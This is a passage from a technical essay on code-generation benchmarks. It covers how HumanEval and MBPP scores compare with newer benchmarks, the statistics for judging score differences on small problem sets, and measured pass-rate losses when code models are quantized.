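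*LiveCodeBench* (2024), which covers 34 chat models and 18 base models, found a different kind of disagreement when it compared pass rates on HumanEval+ with those on its own easy problems. One group of models did about equally well on both, while the other did well on HumanEval+ and badly on LiveCodeBench. Difficulty is a less likely cause because the comparison used only easy problems. The paper suggests overfitting to HumanEval, which could include contamination, but LiveCodeBench's contest problems also have a different format, and some models may have been trained less on it.

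Evidence on larger software projects is limited. In the *TestGenEval* benchmark (2024), models write tests for code from real projects. Its results correlated more strongly with HumanEval than with TestEval, another test-writing benchmark, or MMLU, a general knowledge exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were exceptions, with higher HumanEval scores than their test-writing results would suggest. HumanEval scores therefore give some information about how well models work on real code, though writing tests is only part of that work.

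The reports that Zhu and colleagues collected can't show whether HumanEval scores correlate with SWE-bench scores. Only four of the 117 models had a HumanEval score, so at most four could have had both, which is too few for a correlation to mean much.

Researchers sometimes also check a benchmark by measuring how closely its scores correlate with model size. *SwiftEval* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.30 for HumanEval, compared with 0.50 for its own set of Swift programming problems, and treats the lower figure as a possible sign of memorisation. But new small models often beat old large ones, so a good benchmark's scores needn't correlate strongly with size.

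### Why a high correlation can mislead

In Matton and colleagues' tests, HumanEval scores correlated strongly with scores on the newer LBPP, but Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks between the two benchmarks. The correlation can be strong despite this swap because it depends on how much all the tested models differ.

Suppose that each benchmark score is the model's true ability plus an independent deviation, which covers both luck and how well the benchmark happens to suit that model. If ability has a standard deviation of σ across the models and the deviations have a standard deviation of τ on each benchmark, the expected correlation between the two scores is

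σ² / (σ² + τ²).

If τ is five points, the correlation is 400/425 = 0.94 for a mixed group of weak and strong models with σ = 20. For a group of similar models with σ = 3, it is 9/34 = 0.26, even though the benchmarks are the same.

These correlations also imply how often the benchmarks will agree about two models picked at random from the group. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that both put the pair in the same order is

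1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation. This gives 89% for the mixed group and 59% for the similar one, when tossing a coin would give 50%. People who consult a leaderboard are usually choosing between similar models, so the correlation for the mixed group tells them little about the choice they face.

Liang and colleagues' results contain a real example. These pass rates are for prompts without examples:

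| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.8% | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.8% | 66.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.8% | 66.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.6% | 70.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.5% | 72.2% | 56.4% |

Across the five models, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench scores have a correlation of 0.93. But the two older benchmarks barely separate Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from Qwen3.5-9B. The models tie on HumanEval+ and are 0.1 points apart on MBPP+, but differ by 16 points on LiveCodeBench.

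LiveCodeBench may exaggerate the gap. The problems in this version came out between January and April 2025, after Qwen2.5-Coder was released but before Qwen3.5 was, so only Qwen3.5 could have trained on them. Still, the tie on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ is poor evidence that the two models are equally good.

### Where the old benchmarks still help

People who want to retire the two benchmarks can point out that the top scores are close together, that many of the remaining failures may be faults in the tests, and that leaked problems raise some families' scores more than others'. CodeSOTA itself recommends LiveCodeBench or SWE-bench for comparing the best current models.

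The main argument for keeping HumanEval and MBPP is that they are inexpensive to run and suit weaker models. An evaluation needs only a few hundred short programs, and the original tests run quickly, which matters to a team that has to repeat it often. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a three-billion-parameter model from scratch, with a checkpoint saved every 5,000 steps and more than 200 controlled experiments on data and methods. Testing every variant on whole software projects would be slow and expensive. Cost constrains even small studies. Sharifloo and colleagues left out Gemini and Grok because of the fees, although their four benchmarks had only 865 problems in total.

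A hard benchmark may also be uninformative for a team working on small models. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest set of its coding benchmark, and that Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model tested, scored 3.8%. A small base model would probably score close to zero before and after any improvement. On HumanEval, such a model often scores between 20% and 80%, which leaves plenty of room for its score to rise or fall.

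Newer benchmarks also don't always separate the leading models. On DeepSWE, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 74.2% for the model it introduces, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These five models from four developers are within 1.2 points of each other, even though each still fails about a quarter of the benchmark.

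Realistic tests can be very small, too. DeepSeek collected about 200 coding tasks from its own engineers and kept 30 after checking them for quality. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro scored 67% on these tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70%, a difference of one task.

HumanEval and MBPP are still reasonable for comparing small or early-stage models from different families when their scores clearly differ, preferably alongside a benchmark with other kinds of problems. They can't rank the leading models. For those, Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping saturated benchmarks as sanity checks. If a strong chat model scores only 60%, for example, the test harness probably has a fault.

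## How large must a difference be before it is evidence?

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gap between two models that looks clear can still be due to chance. A model that scores 67.1% solved 110 of them. On 164 other problems of the same kind, it would probably score a few points higher or lower.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees. The score then estimates the model's pass rate on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically misses. With one pass or fail per problem,

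standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N),

where p is the pass rate and N is the number of problems. At a pass rate of 67%, the standard error is 3.7 points on HumanEval and 2.1 on MBPP's 500 test problems. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which for HumanEval means from 60% to 74%.

Treating HumanEval's problems as a random draw is an idealisation, because OpenAI's team wrote them by hand. But without some assumption like this, a score describes performance only on those 164 problems, which few people care about in themselves.

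The interval also relies on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that this approximation usually makes error bars too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. On HumanEval, this matters mainly for scores near 100%. For Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 162 problems, the approximation gives an interval from 97.1% to an impossible 100.5%. The Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends for small sets of pass/fail results, runs from 95.7% to 99.7%. For 110 solved problems, the two methods agree to within half a percentage point.

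### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Suppose a quantized copy of the 67.1% model solves 102 problems, or 62.2%. Its interval runs from 55% to 70% and overlaps most of the baseline's. This overlap is the wrong test of whether the 4.9-point drop could easily be chance, for two reasons.

Two scores can differ significantly even if their 95% intervals overlap, including when the models were tested on different problems. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors. But the standard error of the difference is only about 1.4 times that of one score, so a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level.

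The second reason is more important here. Both models tried the same problems, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Miller's formula for a paired comparison subtracts this shared luck:

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂,

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, problem by problem. If the baseline and its copy get different results on only 16 problems, r is 0.79, and the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 5.3. The drop is therefore about two standard errors and not one.

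### Counting losses and gains

The simplest paired test uses only the flips, the problems that one model passes and the other fails. In this example, there are 12 losses (problems that only the baseline solves) and four gains (problems that only the copy solves):

| | Copy passes | Copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 98 | 12 |
| Baseline fails | 4 | 50 |

The 98 problems that both solve and the 50 that both fail can't show which model is better. If compression did no harm on balance, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed a test on this principle in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, apply an exact, one-sided version to compressed models. With b losses and c gains, they ask how often b + c coin tosses would give b or more heads:

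p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c).

For 12 losses and four gains, p is 2,517/65,536, or 0.038. This is below the conventional limit of 0.05, so the drop counts as statistically significant. If one loss had been a gain instead, the split would be 11 to five, the drop would be 3.7 points, and p would be 0.105.

A p-value of 0.038 means that a harmless change would produce a split at least this lopsided 3.8% of the time, not that there is a 96% chance that compression did harm. The 0.05 threshold is only a convention, and p = 0.06 is nearly as much evidence as p = 0.04.

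The drop needed for significance depends on the number of flips:

| Flips | Most even significant split (losses–gains) | Drop on HumanEval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5–0 | 3.0 points | 0.031 |
| 8 | 7–1 | 3.7 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 4.9 | 0.011 |
| 16 | 12–4 | 4.9 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 6.1 | 0.021 |
| 30 | 20–10 | 6.1 | 0.049 |

Four losses and no gains give p = 0.0625. With one program per problem, a drop of fewer than five problems on HumanEval therefore can't be significant by this test, however few problems flip. A gap of two points, or about three problems, has a p-value of at least 0.125.

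The exact test is slightly too strict because flips come in whole numbers, so its p-value can't land exactly on the 5% limit. With ten flips, an 8–2 split gives p = 0.055 and a 9–1 split gives p = 0.011, with no possible value in between. Arawjo recommends the mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. With mid-p, an 8–2 split is significant (p = 0.033), but an 11–5 split is not (p = 0.072).

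A one-sided test is appropriate only if the evaluator decided in advance to test only for losses. Kübler and colleagues argue that a one-sided test suits compression, where the question is whether the model got worse. Anyone who would also report an improvement should use a two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided splits in the other direction and so doubles the p-value. For a 12–4 split, the p-value becomes 0.077, which is no longer significant.

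Comparisons between families also need the two-sided test, because either model could be better. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4 solves six problems that Qwen3-Coder fails, and Qwen3-Coder solves one that Claude fails. The two-sided p-value is 0.125, so Claude's three-point lead is weak evidence that it is better even at HumanEval-style problems.

### Two kinds of noise

A coin-toss test needs only one answer per problem, but with random sampling each answer is itself partly luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance variation. Data noise comes from which problems happen to be in the benchmark. Prediction noise comes from the model's varying answers to the same problem. Their variances add up to the total:

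total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

The spread of scores across repeated runs of a benchmark measures only prediction noise, because every run uses the same problems. An error bar based on that spread can be tiny even when a different set of problems would have reversed the result. The variation that Yuan and colleagues found between hardware configurations is also only prediction noise.

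Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by drawing many answers per problem and comparing the averages. Wang works out the effect for two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

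Many comparisons in Meta's report on Llama 3 are inconclusive by the unpaired standard. Its confidence intervals for HumanEval extend about seven points to each side, so two scores would have to differ by about ten points to meet that standard.

Readers with only the published scores can still estimate the paired threshold. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score. On HumanEval, the threshold is then about 7 points for two models near 67%, and 4.6 points for two near 90%. An earlier project, *Eval-Arena*, also ran thousands of pairwise comparisons. Its notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, list 6.7 points as the minimum difference for p = 0.05 on HumanEval and HumanEval+.

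These thresholds are for typical pairs of models. A compressed copy usually agrees with its original more often than two unrelated models do, so a smaller gap between their scores can be evidence.

### What averaging can and can't fix

The first few extra answers per problem reduce variance the most. In Miller's example, the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so two thirds of the variance of a single score is prediction noise. Two answers per problem remove a third of the total variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths, and the limit is two thirds however many are added.

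In a paired comparison of similar models, averaging can reduce the noise more, because the same problems are hard for both models and the difference between their scores contains little data noise. In Wang's example from SWE-bench Verified, which compares two models trained from the same checkpoint, the data noise in the difference was about a sixth of the prediction noise. A model and its quantized copy are probably a similar case, although Wang gives no separate figures for them.

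Greedy decoding isn't a substitute for averaging over many samples. If a model has a 55% chance of choosing the right approach to a problem and compression lowers it to 49%, greedy decoding can turn a pass into a failure. Averaged over many samples, the same change would appear as a loss of 0.06 problems. Miller shows how low temperature moves noise from the predictions to the data. In an example with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature to zero removes all the prediction noise but triples the data variance, so the total stays the same.

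Averaging over many answers does not reduce the data noise. It also does not remove the bias from wrong tests, leaked problems or a faulty chat template, because the same fault affects every answer.

Wang cautions that, with enough answers, even a tiny consistent difference in average scores becomes statistically significant, so an evaluator must separately judge whether it is large enough to matter. Wang also warns that the average may be the wrong measure for how people will use the model. For example, if one model answers every question correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, taking the majority of many answers to each question makes both almost perfect.

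A common mistake is to count repeated answers as if they were new problems. If an evaluator repeats both greedy runs behind the 11–5 split (p = 0.105) three more times with identical results, pooling all four runs gives 44 losses and 20 gains. The p-value falls to 0.002, although the repeats add no information. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), which tests models on rarely used programming languages, pools results in this way. It runs 154 HumanEval problems translated into the language Gleam ten times each and applies McNemar's test to the 1,540 results, so its p-values are probably too small.

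Kübler and colleagues recommend averaging each model's scores on each problem and then using a permutation test. For every problem, the evaluator subtracts the copy's average from the baseline's. The evaluator then randomly chooses whether to reverse each difference's sign, as if the two models had swapped results on that problem, and recalculates the overall mean. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is roughly the share of these means that are at least as large as the observed mean. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of quantized coding agents, reports McNemar's test on 345 pairs of results, from 115 problems with three random seeds each, and a second test that treats each problem as one unit.

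### How many problems would be enough?

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the benchmark had too few problems. An evaluator can check for this beforehand by calculating the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%.

Let f be the flip rate, the share of problems on which the two models differ. If compression is harmless, the standard error of the measured difference is √(f/N). A drop is significant in a one-sided 5% test when it exceeds 1.64 of these standard errors. For the measured drop to exceed that limit 80% of the time, the true drop δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.49 in total. Solving for N gives

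N ≈ 6.2 × f / δ².

For a two-sided test, 6.2 becomes 7.8. At a flip rate of 10%, HumanEval can reliably detect a drop of about 6 points, or ten problems. Other cases follow from the same formula:

| Benchmark | Problems | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.3 points | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| MBPP test set | 500 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
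| HumanEval and MBPP test set together | 664 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

At a 10% flip rate, detecting a three-point drop takes about 690 problems, and a one-point drop about 6,200. The HumanEval figures are slightly optimistic because the exact test is stricter than the approximation, especially when there are few flips.

Averaging many answers makes smaller differences detectable, but a one-point drop on HumanEval is still too small to detect. Wang's standard error after pairing and averaging is one to two points, which puts the minimum detectable difference between 2.5 and 5 points.

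Statistically significant drops on a small benchmark also tend to be larger than the true drops. Suppose that compression lowers the true score by one point and causes 16 flips on HumanEval. Only about 9% of tests will then show a significant drop, and the measured drop in those tests will be at least 4.9 points, nearly five times the true one. A large drop in a single HumanEval run therefore needs to be confirmed on a second benchmark.

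A drop of a given size is harder to detect when more problems flip, because the extra losses and gains cancel out and add only noise. Problems that never flip add nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues used this to shorten MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions. They ran the uncompressed model ten times at temperature 0.3 and removed questions whose result never changed. The shortened set had 6,807 questions but kept 86% of the flips that 4-bit quantization had caused on the full set. Removing HumanEval's easiest problems would also save time, but it wouldn't let the benchmark detect smaller drops.

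Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between two sets of scores. The stated variance of each set (1/12) and their correlation (0.5) give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 730 questions. Both figures are several times the size of HumanEval.

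Standard sample-size calculators can cause larger errors. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, considers two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results. A paired two-sided test needs 1,028 problems to detect this difference. Several popular tools give the number needed for each of two independent groups, and the shortcut of multiplying that number by one minus the correlation gives 515.

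### What 25,282 questions can detect

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried their test on a much larger set of questions, taken from six benchmarks on a public leaderboard. The benchmarks cover general reasoning, science, instruction-following, maths, professional knowledge and multi-step puzzles, but not coding. The set has 25,282 questions. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they used only 20,282, leaving out the maths questions because a formatting mismatch had pushed its maths score close to zero.

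They first reran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in four ways that should have had no effect: with nothing changed, with different serving software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped, but the overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points, and the test correctly found no significant drop.

They then tested 13 compressed versions. In the table, "FP8 attention" means the weights stay in 16 bits, while the attention calculation and the model's stored record of earlier tokens use 8 bits.

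| Model | Compression | Drop in points | Flips | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | W4A16 | 1.73 | 12.6% | < 0.00001 |
| | W8A16 | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 |
| | W8A8-INT | 0.02 | 7.5% | 0.46 |
| | W8A8-FP | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| | W8A8-FP, dynamic scaling | 0.05 | 7.6% | 0.40 |
| | FP8 attention | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | W4A16 | 39.46 | 53.1% | < 0.00001 |
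| | W8A8-INT | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| | W8A8-FP, dynamic scaling | 0.20 | 3.2% | 0.063 |
| | FP8 attention | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | W4A16 | 0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |
| | W8A8-FP, dynamic scaling | 0.09 | 6.8% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | Half of the weights removed | 2.59 | 21.0% | < 0.00001 |

Four of the significant drops are smaller than one point. People who compress models often treat differences of up to two points as negligible, and by that rule the 4-bit versions of the small Llama and of Mistral would both have passed.

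The direction of the flips matters more than their number. For the small Llama model, W8A8-FP and FP8 attention caused almost the same number of flips. With W8A8-FP, 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains nearly cancelled out, while FP8 attention had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, a net loss of 199.

A drop in score doesn't identify its cause. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 39 points at 4 bits, but quantization probably wasn't the reason. The drop was much smaller when the team spot-checked the same model in other serving software, so they suspect a bug in vLLM, the software they had used for the original test.

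The sparse model, in which two of every four weights are zero, was trained further after pruning. Although its average score fell by only 2.6 points, it lost 6.3 points on maths and 3.5 on professional knowledge, and gained 5.4 on instruction-following and 8.1 on puzzles.

A benchmark the size of HumanEval would probably have missed all of these except the collapse. With the same drop and flip rate, a test of 164 problems would detect the small Llama model's loss from 4-bit quantization about 15% of the time and the sparse model's loss about 18% of the time.

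Flip rates on coding problems may also be higher than these averages. When the small Llama model was rerun unchanged, 328 of the 331 flips were on the maths questions, where the model writes out a solution. On those questions, 6.6% flipped in the rerun and 18.9% after 4-bit quantization. Models also write programs token by token, so the 10% and 20% columns in the table of minimum detectable differences are probably more realistic for HumanEval than the 5% column.

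### When there are many comparisons

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm in up to one of every 20 comparisons where nothing has changed. An evaluator who tests 20 harmless versions of a model independently has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with eight comparisons p must be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

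*Quantize with Confidence?*, a 2026 study of code generation, uses Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons across six 4-bit versions of each model. *Beyond Accuracy* makes eight comparisons. One agent with 32 billion parameters differed significantly from its baseline after AWQ quantization, but no difference remained significant after the correction. With only 115 problems, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that quantization did no harm.

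Kübler and colleagues' results also need a correction for multiple testing, because they ran three tests on each compressed version and counted it as worse if any of the three was significant. The first test, whose p-values are in the table, pools all the questions. The second checks whether the worst of the six benchmark results is too bad to be chance, and the third combines the six separate p-values. For the W8A16 version of the small Llama model, the pooled test gives p = 0.21, but the other two give 0.014 and 0.013. Much of that signal comes from the science benchmark, with 17 losses and four gains.

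With 13 versions and three tests each, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/39, or about 0.0013. The W8A16 result doesn't meet it, and neither does the 0.29-point drop in the large Llama model with FP8 attention, which the team presents as proof of the method's sensitivity. The smallest drop that clearly meets the limit is 0.61 points, though Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here because the three tests use the same data.

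Leaderboards involve even more comparisons, because ten models form 45 pairs. Kotawala made 40 comparisons among five open models with seven to eight billion parameters on four non-coding benchmarks. A gap counts as "resolved" if the benchmark is large enough to detect a true gap of that size 80% of the time with a two-sided 5% test.

| Gap between the two models | Comparisons | Unresolved | Unresolved after Bonferroni |
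|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2–5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5–15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under this standard, a gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors wide to count as resolved. That corresponds to p = 0.005, which is stricter than the usual threshold of 0.05. HumanEval has fewer questions than any of the four benchmarks, the smallest of which has more than 1,100, so the same standard would require a gap larger than five points on HumanEval.

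Kotawala also compared adjacently ranked models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro. Even with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps were unresolved, although one of those four was significant by the ordinary test (p = 0.008).

The number of unresolved gaps rose to six when Kotawala allowed for clustering, the tendency of questions on the same subject to favour the same model. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points, mostly because of a few subjects. Resolving that gap would take 433 questions if they were independent, but it takes about 13,600 with clustering. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 14 subjects, and other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine gaps unresolved.

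Clustering could matter for HumanEval and MBPP too. More than three quarters of MBPP's test problems are about maths or lists, so a model that is especially good at lists can lead by more than its general skill justifies. Neither Miller nor Kotawala measured the effect on these two benchmarks.

Miller found that treating the ten versions of each problem as a group made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages. The standard error is also too small when HumanEval's translations into other programming languages are counted as separate problems. HumanEval and HumanEval+ overlap even more, because they share all their problems and often test the same programs. If a compressed model scores lower on both, that is much closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

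## What happens to pass rates when a model is compressed?

Published tests of compressed code models mostly find no measurable loss in pass rate at eight bits per weight, little or none at four, and a large loss at two. The two-bit results are convincing because the drops are often more than ten points. The evidence that four-bit models lose nothing is much weaker, because few studies used enough problems to detect a drop of two or three points.

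### Early tests

*Greener yet Powerful* (Wei, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2023) tested three 8-bit quantized versions of each of five code models from two early families, CodeGen and InCoder. Each version generated ten answers per problem on HumanEval and MBPP. Of the 30 pass@1 scores, 15 were above the baseline and 15 were below it, with changes from −4.2 to +3.4 points.

The even split is weaker evidence than it looks. The 30 scores amount to far fewer independent results, because the three versions of each model are compared with the same baseline. If that baseline scored low by chance, all three versions seem better than they are. All three versions of CodeGen-6B beat their baseline on both benchmarks, and all three versions of InCoder-1.3B fell below theirs on both.

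One compressed version of CodeGen-6B gained 3.4 points on MBPP at pass@1 but lost 3.1 at pass@5, probably because its answers had become less varied. Wei and colleagues also tested 4-bit quantization on CodeGen-2B, which scored 20.9% on HumanEval before compression. It scored 18.5% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, but only 0.6% with 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations.

Nyamsuren tested five models with about seven billion parameters on 608 problems in Lua, which is much rarer in training data than Python. All but 50 of the problems are translations from HumanEval and MBPP. The average pass rate was 43.1% at 8 bits, 40.9% at 4 bits and 26.4% at 2 bits. The 2-bit CodeGemma solved none of the problems and produced strings of unrelated words. Without it, the 2-bit average was 33.0%.

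Nyamsuren didn't test 16-bit versions of these models, so the results can't show how much compression to 8 bits had already lowered pass rates. But the 4-bit copies beat smaller uncompressed models that take up about as much memory.

CodeQwen had the largest drop in pass rate between eight and four bits, from 50.0% to 42.9%, or 43 problems. The share of its programs with syntax errors rose from 16% to 26%, while the share that crashed or failed a test fell. Nyamsuren's stop sequences included a blank line, which would cut off any function with a blank line in the middle. If the 4-bit version used blank lines more often, part of its loss came from formatting.

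### Down to two bits

Giagnorio, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Large Language Models*, used a newer method called AQLM. It replaces each group of eight weights with a sum of vectors, one from each of several learned lists called codebooks, instead of rounding each weight separately. Choosing a vector from a codebook of 2¹⁵ takes 15 bits, so two codebooks take 30 bits per eight weights, or 3.75 bits per weight, which Giagnorio and colleagues round to four.

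They tested two models with about seven billion parameters on 161 HumanEval problems in Python and 158 translated into Java, with 20 answers per problem:

| Bits per weight | Size | CodeLlama, Python | CodeLlama, Java | DeepSeek-Coder, Python | DeepSeek-Coder, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.5 GB | 29.8% | 32.2% | 45.8% | 41.4% |
| 8 | 7.5 GB | 29.7% | 31.6% | 46.2% | 41.9% |
| 4 | 4.0 GB | 29.1% | 30.7% | 45.2% | 41.4% |
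| 3 | 3.8 GB | 24.3% | 26.5% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| 2 | 2.3 GB | 16.4% | 14.1% | 27.6% | 23.2% |

With 20 answers per problem, most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of problems. Wang estimates that a gap of two to four points is then enough to count as evidence in a paired comparison on HumanEval. The 2-bit copies lost far more than that, and the 3-bit copies lost between 3.7 and 5.7 points in all four columns. The 4-bit copies lost between 0 and 1.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance on so few problems.

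The 3-bit copies are also only 5% smaller than the 4-bit ones, probably because the software stores each 12-bit code in 16 bits.

Giagnorio and colleagues conclude that 4-bit quantization causes no significant decrease in pass rates, yet they mark CodeLlama's 1.5-point drop in Java as significant by McNemar's test. That drop equals fewer than three of the 158 problems. Their odds ratio is 1.29, meaning 1.29 losses for every gain. With 20 pairs of answers per problem, or 3,160 pairs in total, this ratio and the 1.5-point drop fit about 210 losses and 163 gains. They therefore seem to have counted every answer as a separate problem, which makes their p-values too small.

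The study also used 95 problems from McEval, a benchmark that covers many programming languages. On its 53 Java problems, the pass rate fell by 4.0 points for the 4-bit copy of CodeLlama and rose by 3.3 for that of DeepSeek-Coder. The study reports both changes as significant, though each amounts to about two problems. The 4-bit copies lost about half a point on average across all 414 problems and both models.

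The calibration data made a large difference at two bits. The copies in the table used random samples from a general text collection, of which about 6% was code from GitHub. Giagnorio and colleagues then tried a mix of Python and Java code with programming discussions from Stack Overflow. On the Python problems, this raised CodeLlama's 2-bit score from 16.4% to 23.9% and DeepSeek-Coder's from 27.6% to 35.7%, recovering about half of the loss. Calibrating on code alone worked about as well. At four bits and above, the choice of data had no consistent effect.

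They also trained the 2-bit copies to imitate the original model. For the copies calibrated on random data, this raised the two Python scores to 19.9% and 33.0%, a smaller gain than better calibration data had produced.

### Llama 3.1 at three sizes

Kurtić and colleagues tested the Llama 3.1 chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each cell gives the HumanEval score and then the HumanEval+ score, in percent:

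| Format | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (BF16) | 67.3 / 60.7 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 86.8 / 80.1 |
| W8A8-FP | 67.3 / 61.3 | 80.0 / 75.0 | 87.0 / 81.0 |
| W8A8-INT | 67.1 / 60.0 | 78.7 / 74.0 | 86.9 / 80.4 |
| W4A16-INT | 67.1 / 59.1 | 80.5 / 74.2 | 85.1 / 78.9 |

Recovery is the compressed model's score as a percentage of the baseline's. In these coding tests, it averaged 99.9% for the 8-bit formats and 98.9% for the 4-bit one. At 98.9% recovery, a model that scores 75% would lose 0.8 percentage points, or just over one HumanEval problem.

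Kurtić and colleagues don't say how many answers they generated per problem. But Neural Magic's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2024), the developer's page for a 4-bit 8B model, lists the same HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores and the commands used to produce them. Those commands generate 50 answers per problem at temperature 0.2, or 8,200 programs in all.

If the other models had as many answers, the table has almost no prediction noise, and the standard error of a difference is probably no more than one to two points. The largest of the 18 changes from the baseline is 1.7 points, so none is clear evidence of a loss. But a true loss of one point would produce similar results, so the table can't prove that a format is lossless.

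On HumanEval+, the 4-bit copy scored below its baseline at all three sizes, by 1.6, 0.6 and 1.2 points. For the 8B and 70B models, the share of programs that passed only the original tests also rose by 1.4 points. We would expect this if 4-bit rounding made a model slightly worse at edge cases, but 1.4 points is only about two problems, and at 405B the share fell by 0.5 points.

### Does GPTQ beat AWQ on code?

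Kurtić and colleagues also claim that GPTQ beats AWQ on practical tasks, especially coding. For the 8B model, the 4-bit GPTQ copy scored 67.1% on HumanEval and the AWQ copy scored 63.0%, a gap of about seven problems.

Neural Magic published commands only for its own copy, but the AWQ score of 63.0% must be an average too. With one answer per problem, 103 solved problems would give 62.8% and 104 would give 63.4%. Two answers per problem can't produce 63.0% either, so there were at least three. If there were 50 answers per problem, the gap between the two copies is at least two standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that this GPTQ copy was better than this AWQ copy at HumanEval-style problems. The GPTQ copy also led by 3.0 points on MBPP.

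The evidence that GPTQ is generally better than AWQ is weaker. Kurtić and colleagues compared only one GPTQ copy and one AWQ copy at each model size, and an AWQ copy tuned as carefully as the GPTQ copy might have scored closer to it. For the 70B model, GPTQ led by only 1.1 points on each benchmark, which could easily be chance.

### Very large models at two and three bits

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, and V3, an ordinary chat model, each have 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek uses an 8-bit format for both, so the baseline is already 8-bit. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller copies of both models and of V3-0324, a later version of V3, generating four answers per coding problem. In the table, "LCB" is LiveCodeBench, and the average bits per weight are for R1. The dynamic versions give more bits to the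 parts of the model where rounding does the most harm.

| Version | Average bits | R1, MBPP | R1, LCB | V3, MBPP | V3, LCB | V3-0324, MBPP | V3-0324, LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 92.60% | 64.16% | 87.75% | 36.21% | 89.03% | 49.73% |
| Standard 4-bit | 4.8 | 91.60% | 62.41% | 87.18% | 37.40% | 88.63% | 47.88% |
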